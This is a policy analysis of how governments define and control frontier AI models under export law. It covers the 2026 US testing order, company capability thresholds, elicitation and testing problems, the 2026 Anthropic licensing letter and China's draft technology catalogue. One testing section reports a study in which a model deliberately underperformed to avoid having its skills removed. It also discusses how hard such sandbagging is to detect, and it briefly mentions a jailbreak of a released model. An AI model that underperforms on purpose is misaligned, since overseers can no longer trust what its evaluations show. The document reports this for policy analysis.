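Unlike the House draft of the same date, 2 June, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has no compute figure. It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can find out from the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

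The 2023 definition named three dangers, but this one covers only hacking. It would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Little else is public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define the models it covers. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered among the things outsiders did not know. The administration had agreed in September to a settlement of sorts with a nonprofit that sued for the documents, but it then declined to produce the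 key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has influenced at least one release through this kind of review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch. This was before the framework was final, and neither side published a score that would explain the restriction or its end. (The letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic in June restricted named models and set no score.)

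*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order was. A test does measure danger more directly than a count of operations. But exporters also need to know how the rules apply to them, and Trump's order does badly on this. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that most staff at AI companies lack the security clearances to see how the testing system works.

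De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will face review. She notes that export controls have long combined public limits, such as encryption key length, with secret assessment methods. Officials could likewise publish a simple screening figure and the kinds of ability that trigger a review, while keeping the test itself classified.

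Developers may train on published test questions, which is a likely reason why open models lag further behind closed ones on private questions than on public ones. Machine-tool tests don't have this problem, since a builder can't make a lathe more accurate by reading ISO 230-2. Keeping AI test questions secret makes the results harder for developers to distort, but it also makes the test harder for exporters to apply. De Mooy's compromise reduces this difficulty without removing it, because a developer who knows only the kind of ability tested still can't calculate its model's score.

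### What AI companies have written down

AI companies have had more practice than governments at setting capability thresholds. Several have published safety frameworks that require them to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. They revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the 2025 editions. "Uplift" is the extra ability a user gains from the model compared with working without it.

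| Company and edition | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | None; cyber operations were listed for further study |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("High" level) | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
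| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Each of these thresholds describes a change in what a person could do, not a test score, so the company has to infer from its tests whether the model would bring about that change. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is helpful because it keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary tools improve. DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of expected harm, and two competent teams could easily disagree about that estimate.

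Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case. The company gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also used Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both without safeguards. Average scores were 25% (±13 points) with the internet alone, 42% (±11) with Sonnet 4 and 63% (±13) with Opus 4. Scores were therefore about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4 as with the internet alone, and about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4.

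Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied stricter protections against theft of the weights and against weapons-related requests. It released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. The margins around the two models' scores overlap, so this trial alone would be weak support for treating them differently, but Anthropic also ran other tests.

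OpenAI reasoned the same way in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can operate a computer, as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to hacking in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had trained that model directly to find software flaws, so a test based on design purpose might also have covered it.

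Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it has become to measure the capabilities of the strongest models precisely. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. If an export entry had set the limit at 12 hours, the best estimate would have put Mythos above it, but the interval included values on both sides of it.

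These companies applied their stricter safeguards when they could not exclude a danger. An export entry would have to specify who has the burden of proof in such cases. If a licence requirement applies only to models that have been shown to exceed a score, a developer benefits from testing badly. If it applies unless the developer has shown that the model falls below the score, a small firm that can't afford good tests needs a licence even for a harmless product. Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards at moderate cost because it still sold Opus 4 to everyone. A presumption of denial, like the one in entry 4E091, would make such caution much more expensive, and companies would dispute margins of error.

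### One model, many scores

Elicitation is the effort made in testing to bring out the best performance a model can give. It includes clear instructions, software tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Suppose that a model has a chance p of completing a simulated break-in each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

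The table uses p = 2% and an invented price of $50 per attempt.

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 2% |
| 10 | $500 | 18% |
| 100 | $5,000 | 87% |
| 200 | $10,000 | 98% |

A tester with $500 would probably report that the model cannot do the task, and a criminal with $10,000 would almost certainly succeed. The table somewhat exaggerates this difference because it treats attempts as independent, whereas a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Even so, a legal limit is incomplete unless it specifies a budget, a list of tools and a required success rate. METR's results for Mythos Preview depended heavily on the required success rate. At 50%, the model was beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably. At 80%, it was within that range, and at 95%, no model scored well because each fails some quite short tasks.

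Showing that a model lacks an ability is especially hard. A model that fails a task in all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a buyer who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Benchmarks also saturate, because once the best models complete nearly every task, the score no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. Testers then need harder tasks, and any law that names the old benchmark has to change. Mythos Preview reached the top of the range that METR's test suite for long tasks can measure, and better models have followed. A fixed limit would remain usable, since a saturated test still shows that a model exceeds it, but officials could not use that test to set a higher limit.

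Models may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, gave several models an arithmetic test and a document warning that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The set-up was artificial, and models have changed a lot in the two years since, but a licence threshold gives a model a very similar reason to underperform if it has developed the goal of being released.

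Detecting this is difficult. In a December 2025 exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, methods that used only a model's answers and written reasoning were largely ineffective. More promising methods needed deep access to the model, which outside testers often lack.

An accurate test can also measure the wrong capability. In the Anthropic trial, participants wrote plans but did not have to carry them out. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Still, the trial is evidence that a model that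 greatly improves people's written plans may help them only a little in the laboratory.

The gap between test results and real-world ability is narrower for hacking, because models can be tested on real software, such as the programs in which organisations using Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. A simulated company network is less realistic because it may have no staff watching for intruders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-defended target.

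The last problem is that, under export law, companies normally classify their own products. The builder of a gear grinder has little room to get a flattering result from a published measurement, but an AI developer testing its own model chooses the tools, the prompts and when to stop. Even an honest developer may stop early, because further elicitation can only move the model towards needing a licence. This puts developers that test more thoroughly at a disadvantage. The 2023 order and the company frameworks were less exposed to this problem because a high score led only to reports or to safeguards the company chose itself.

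### Outside testers, margins and filters

Government testing would answer part of that objection. CAISI already runs voluntary tests of models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 and many other leading companies joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements did not cover all the leading companies or require public reporting. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator. But De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

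A government tester has its own conflict of interest if it also sets the limit, as the NSA director does under the June order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, between the developers and the deciding agencies. These centres have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work would keep them from depending on money from the developers they assess. Officials would still make the final decision. The proposal would add delay, which matters when an open model may match a closed one within months.

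Regulators can allow for uncertain scores by leaving a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the one they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind does this by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. The 2023 order similarly directed the Energy Department to build tests that could assess near-term extrapolations of models' capabilities. In a company's framework, a wide margin does little harm because the result is more testing. In an export entry, it would make the control overbroad by requiring licences for harmless models. The lower score therefore works better as a trigger for government testing than as the limit itself.

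Periodic retesting deals with changes in capability after release. The lathe entry's eighteen-month check on machines close to the limit is a precedent, but that interval would be too long for AI, where users find better tools and prompts within weeks. The House draft's definition of "substantial modification" provides a better trigger. It includes offering a new way to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Retesting works for hosted models and for weights that have not yet been exported, but weights that have already left the country cannot be recalled, so their first test has to be good enough.

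Testing every model would be very burdensome, so training compute is still useful for choosing which models to test. The legal research institute LawAI recommends compute as an initial filter and capability evaluations as a promising complement, and Heim and Koessler took a similar position in 2024. De Mooy also calls compute a screen, "not a definition of risk".

Officials can set a filter's threshold low because a developer wrongly caught by it only has to pay for a test, but they would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may fall below any threshold high enough to exempt university laboratories. To cover such models, officials would need the power to order a test when they have other evidence of capability, such as published scores.

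### Testing Models A, B and C

Suppose an export entry covers a model's weights if the model can break into at least ten of twenty simulated company networks without human help. Testers remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and spend up to $5,000 on each network. Only developers who used at least 10^25 operations have to run the test.

| | Model A (general, online only) | Model B (general, open-weight) | Model C (designs proteins) |
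|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3×10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Must its developer test it? | Yes | Yes, exactly at the filter | No |
| Likely result | Over the limit | Close to the limit | Would fail every network |
| Effect of the entry | Licence needed to send the weights abroad | None once the weights are public | None |

Model A is the easiest case. Nobody designed it for attacks, which probably kept it out of the intrusion entries, but a test measures capability regardless of purpose. The model might score zero with its refusals in place, so the result depends on the instruction to remove them. Its developer learns the result only after paying for the training, whereas under a compute limit it would have known beforehand whether the model was covered.

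Model B might break into nine of the twenty networks. That is under the limit, but with only twenty networks tested, the true success rate could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. To be sure, a regulator would need a larger set of networks or a margin below the limit. If the filter had been "above 10^25 training operations", as in the European law, nobody would have had to test B, although it nearly matches A. The result also may not hold for long, because once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy until it breaks into eleven, and published weights fall outside the export regulations whatever the score.

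Model C would need a different test, and the existing biological thresholds fit it poorly. The 2023 definition and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI concern help for people with little expertise, but only trained researchers can do much with a protein design. If C is dangerous, it is because it would let an expert make something worse than they could alone. To test that directly, a laboratory would have to make the toxins C designs and see whether they work, which no sensible regulator would require for a licence. Testers could instead have C redesign harmless proteins with similar structures, though success with those would be only indirect evidence about toxins.

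## Controls on a use, a user or a named model

The maker of Model C, the protein designer, would struggle to test whether the model helps experts make toxins, but it can easily check which laboratory is asking for a copy. Governments can regulate exports without defining a dangerous capability. They often do so with catch-all controls, which require a licence because of who will receive a product or what they will do with it, even if no control-list entry covers the product. They can also name a single company's product, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's AI models.

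### What an exporter must know

The American catch-all controls, in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, cover weapons of mass destruction and "military-intelligence" uses and users (broadly, the intelligence services of foreign armed forces) in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that they apply to any item, and also to "support" from Americans, such as a contract, a service or a job. An American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign weapons programme even if she sends nothing abroad.

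Overbreadth is much less of a problem with these controls, because ordinary customers never trigger them. A university can buy a protein-design program without a licence, but a weapons laboratory cannot. The controls also stay useful for longer, because they do not depend on what counts as advanced in a given year.

Controls on a use or user require the seller to know its customer. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* notes that "knowledge" includes having reason to know. The legal definition also covers awareness of a high probability, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* expected officials to rely on that part in future cases. If a new company whose only customer is a Chinese military institute orders 5,000 advanced chips, a seller who avoids asking about the institute can still break the law by filling the order.

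In May 2025, when Commerce stopped enforcing its rule on model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance applying these controls to AI training. It said that access to advanced chips for training models could enable weapons and military-intelligence uses in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. Under the guidance, an exporter may need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train models for companies headquartered in those places and that someone will use the resulting model for weapons or military intelligence.

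The guidance does not depend on how capable the model is, so better training methods cannot make it obsolete. But it is very hard to establish who will eventually use a general-purpose model. A chip seller might learn that a data centre is training a chatbot for a Chinese firm, but it can hardly know whether an intelligence service will use the chatbot two years later. The November 2026 rule on remote access dropped the condition about eventual use and depends only on whom the data centre will serve, which is a less precise test but one the seller can check.

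### Letters to a single company

BIS can also settle the question of knowledge by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to buyers in China who might be involved in weapons work. The letters are private, and broader public restrictions often follow them. The 2025 letter to Nvidia about the H20 chip was similar.

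The main attraction of a letter is speed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a letter takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary rule may have to go through public comment. Officials also don't need to find wording that fits every similar product. A letter suits a shipment of chips to a suspicious buyer, where the product, the buyer and the destination are all known. The June 2026 letter, by contrast, named the product but covered every foreign buyer.

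### The Anthropic letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then reportedly found a way past the safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive told the government about it.

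On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Under the regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered, for example, a Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

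Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night, including Americans. A ban limited to a few countries would have been easier to follow, because an online service can usually tell a user's approximate location but not their nationality.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions that the letter cited:

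- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user.

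According to Reuters, Lutnick reasoned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a friendly country, but the same is true of almost any online service, so this argument would justify a worldwide control on all of them.

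Commerce also had to treat use of a hosted model as an export, which the Harvard Law Review essay called a considerable stretch. According to the essay, Commerce would point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The essay compared this with compiled software, which a foreigner in the United States can receive without a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct some of the source code. Rozenshtein suggested another route, treating certain answers as controlled technology because they contain information necessary for making hacking tools. The letter did not rely on particular answers or name any such tools. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

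On 26 June a second letter partly lifted the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 became available without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with safeguards against hacking, stayed under control four days longer than Mythos 5, the stronger model it was based on. This was presumably because Fable 5 was for the general public, while officials could vet each organisation that received Mythos 5.

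Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. They had lasted 18 days.

### Speed, secrecy and the missing standard

The government's case begins with the jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Officials reportedly told Anthropic that the National Security Agency had verified it, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). If all this is right, a rule that took months to write would have come too late, because attackers could have used the model in the meantime.

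Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from any leading developer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Outsiders cannot settle the factual dispute because neither side has published the jailbreak or the tests.

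Publishing a jailbreak would teach other people to use it, which justifies keeping it secret but does not explain why the standard was secret too. Lutnick's letter identified a risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but did not say which ability of the models created it. A sentence such as "can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them when a user bypasses its safeguards" would have told Anthropic what to fix and other developers what to check, without giving attackers anything useful.

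On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the ability was unique to these models, whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, and what would lead them to lift the requirement (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless".

The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the process the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered at a congressional hearing in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that such letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications, and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. His answer fits the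 military-intelligence provision, which exists for letters of this kind. It is less convincing for the emerging-technology provision, which has the separate procedure the members were asking about.

### What naming a product settles

A control that names a product is unambiguous. Anthropic did not need to count training operations, commission a test or examine its engineers' intentions to know which models were covered. It shut both models down within hours, because a hosted model has a chokepoint in the company's own servers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks, but this objection applies mainly to software that people can copy.

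Other developers learned only that they might receive the next letter. OpenAI could not tell from it whether its own models might face a similar order, although Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. There is also a clear risk of favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the warning about Fable 5 came from a company that sells its own AI services. Neither fact shows that the decision was wrong, but officials had no public standard they could use to show that it was fair.

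It is also unclear whether the control covers later versions. The letter's central sentence refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", but another passage names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the longer names govern, Fable 5.1, which appeared on 1 September, would have been uncontrolled even if it had the same weakness. If the shorter names govern, the company could fix every flaw in the next model and still need a licence because of its name. The American and Japanese governments managed with a list of named supercomputers for seven years in the 1980s, but they were tracking about ten machines, whereas Anthropic released two new versions of Fable in under six months.

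Officials could use a letter as a stopgap and later replace it with a description. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish them in the temporary series of entries it used for satellite-image software in 2020. That would have given every developer the same notice, but the drafters would still have faced the difficulties of defining the ability. Commerce instead ended the control without publishing a description.

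The shutdown also did harm abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that China's Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. They treat this as a response to the ban, but Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the ban affected at most its timing and marketing. Damage to trust is more plausible, since any foreign business could see that it might lose access overnight. They also write that the ban on foreign nationals shut most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. This is an overstatement, because their figure counts foreign-born staff, many of whom are presumably citizens or permanent residents.

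### A licensing system in practice

The June order on testing models for advanced hacking abilities is formally voluntary. But two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme was in practice a compulsory approval system. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in August.

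OpenAI agreed to the request, and nobody had to apply for anything. But S&P Global reports that Kessler also warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer ignores the order's procedure. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to take that into account. This arrangement is a licence in the ordinary sense of the word, except that developers have no published criteria to meet and no refusal to appeal against.

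Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing system" in *Lawfare* in October. The open questions he listed included who has seen the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In his earlier article, he accepted that a different administration might have restricted Mythos for legitimate reasons, but he was mainly worried about unchecked discretion. He imagined a president who named his own party's national committee a trusted partner, giving it early access to a new model before an election, and excluded the opposing party. He proposed that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model only with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional power to overrule them.

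Rasser (2026) proposed a more detailed scheme in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A statutory agency would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, then issue a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would justify restricted access. The government would bear the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. This would keep most of the speed of a letter. Officials would still need a standard for telling a narrow jailbreak from a serious one, which depends on tests that developers and governments have found hard to design.

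A lasting regime of this kind might set different rules for different countries instead of banning all foreigners. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which foreign customers get hosted versions with fewer tools or weaker performance, depending on their country. Nvidia's slower chips for China are a precedent. A weaker hosted model is cheaper to make than a weaker chip, but the developer would have to be sure that a jailbreak could not unlock the stronger model.

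### Regulating the developer

A year before the letter, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating the companies at the frontier instead of naming a model or an ability, much as American law puts special duties on large banks. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

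They give several reasons for basing rules on the company. Its spending changes more slowly than its models do, and officials with no technical training can follow it. A company-wide rule also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one, which the Anthropic letter left unclear. It can cover dangers not tied to a particular model, such as weak protection of a secret training method. Finally, a rule triggered by a dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to look for one, which a spending threshold does not.

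Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They argue that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few companies involved. They concede that if abilities such as help with biological weapons spread widely, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models from companies that spend less than the limit.

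The proposal concerns domestic duties such as disclosure and safety audits, and it would need changes to work as an export control. A rule that required a licence for all of a covered company's weights would include its translation tools and spam filters. A rule limited to its most capable models would again need a definition of capability. Even the sample wording contains a functional definition, since the spending must go towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and may match typical human cognition. This definition matters less than it would in a control-list entry, because nobody will seriously dispute that a company spending $1 billion on general-purpose models is covered.

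For export control, a list of developers might work best as a filter. Officials could require the largest companies to report new abilities and give notice before sending weights abroad, then use that information to decide on individual licences. Small developers would be exempt, which would spare most of them a burden but leave a gap if one of them had distilled a stronger model.

### The three models under these controls

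| Control | Model A (general, online only) | Model B (general, open-weight) | Model C (designs proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all on weapons and military intelligence | Covers sending the weights; serving a known military customer may count as "support" | Does not cover the public weights; helping a military user adapt them may need a licence | Covers any recipient the maker has reason to suspect |
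| Letter naming the model | Can shut it down in hours, if the courts accept that use is an export | Useless once the weights are public | Can stop further copies, but cannot recall those already sent |
| Spending limit for developers | Probably covers its maker | Depends on the maker's budget | Probably does not cover its maker |

Model C is the best suited to a catch-all control. Its maker already chooses which researchers receive it, so the maker can ask about their work and refuse a laboratory with links to a weapons programme. Officials do not need a limit on training compute, which would also cover models for washing-powder enzymes, or a test that involves making toxins. A researcher can still get a copy by lying, or from a colleague who obtained one honestly.

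Model A's developer has millions of customers and reads few of their requests. It might have reason to know about an account in an army unit's name, but not about an officer using a private account. A letter naming Model A would cut off the officer, but also every other customer. It would not apply to Model A's successor unless the name it used was broad enough to include that model or officials sent another letter.

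Neither the catch-all nor the letter works for Model B, because published weights fall outside the regulations and no supplier remains to monitor customers. If a Chinese company built the model, the remaining American control is on the chips. The May 2025 guidance would have applied only if the seller knew that someone intended Model B for weapons or military intelligence, and its developer was building a general assistant.

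## China's 2026 draft list, which mixes several kinds of definition

If Model B's developer were Chinese, Chinese export law would apply to it too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI items define technologies by training compute, model size, world ranking, training data, test scores, function and use.

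The catalogue is one of China's three main export-control documents, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition. The other two are lists of dual-use items. The catalogue has covered some AI since August 2020, when the ministries restricted speech recognition and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. Those entries named functions without setting numerical thresholds, much like the headings on which BIS consulted in 2018. The restrictions came weeks after the US government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, which depends on personalised recommendation.

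The public could comment on the new draft until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which follows the official annex item by item, found no final list on the ministry's pages on 28 October. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed.

One part already applies. Since the day of publication, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, though registering does not give them a licence. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says that companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered, and that the duty extends to exports already under way. The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under the control of a foreign owner.

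The last of these probably reflects the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent whose maker moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta for $2–2.5 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) argues that the case did much to bring about the new controls. Chinese officials prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The draft therefore has two purposes, to stop dangerous technology from spreading and to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. A definition that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

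### The AI items

This table combines the annex's limits, as Token Runner and Rong give them, with the ministry's descriptions.

| Item | Kind of definition | What it covers | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Size and rank | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Models trained on "important data" | Training data | Any size | Restricted |
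| Models trained on "core data" | Training data | Any size | Prohibited |
| Agents | Test scores | Set levels of planning, teamwork, tool use or real-time control | Restricted |
| Agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Use and test scores | The same levels | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Function | | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Function | | Restricted |
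| AI chip design | Technical threshold | Chips made at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Technology for large computing clusters | Technical threshold | Clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips | Restricted |

Companies could not export a prohibited technology at all. For a restricted one they could apply for a licence.

### Parameters and rank

The compute limit is the same figure that BIS put into entry 4E091 and never enforced. The parameter limit is new in export control, at least as a condition sufficient on its own. It is the easiest limit to check, because anyone who has the weights can count them, whereas outsiders can only estimate training compute.

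The parameter and compute limits are close together for a model that uses all its weights on every token. By BIS's formula of 6ND, such a model with 2 trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. But many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only a small share of the weights on any one token. If a model with 2 trillion weights uses a tenth of them on each token, training it on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.9×10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute limit, so only the parameter limit covers this model.

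Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability. A developer can train a 3-trillion-parameter model, use its outputs to train a model half that size, and export the smaller one. The limit was also low from the start. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, and in August TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion.

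The rank is the most unusual limit in the draft. A note in the annex defines it as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Because the limit is relative, it would cover about the same number of models even if every model improved tenfold, and officials would not have to revise it. No other kind of limit on computers, chips or AI models has needed so little revision to keep up with the technology.

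The drawback is that a developer cannot work out its status in advance, because that depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a Chinese company's model ranks ninth when the company signs a contract to install it for a bank in Dubai. If two better models appear before delivery, the company no longer needs a licence on this ground. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and December 2026. If the ranking counts each separately, one American company could push two Chinese models out of the top ten without any change in their capabilities.

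The phrase "mainstream public evaluations" is also open to dispute. Open models trail closed ones by different amounts on public and private tests, so a model could be eighth on one ranking and fourteenth on another. A model that nobody outside the company has tried has no public rank. The limits on compute and parameters would still apply to it, which is a good reason to have all three criteria.

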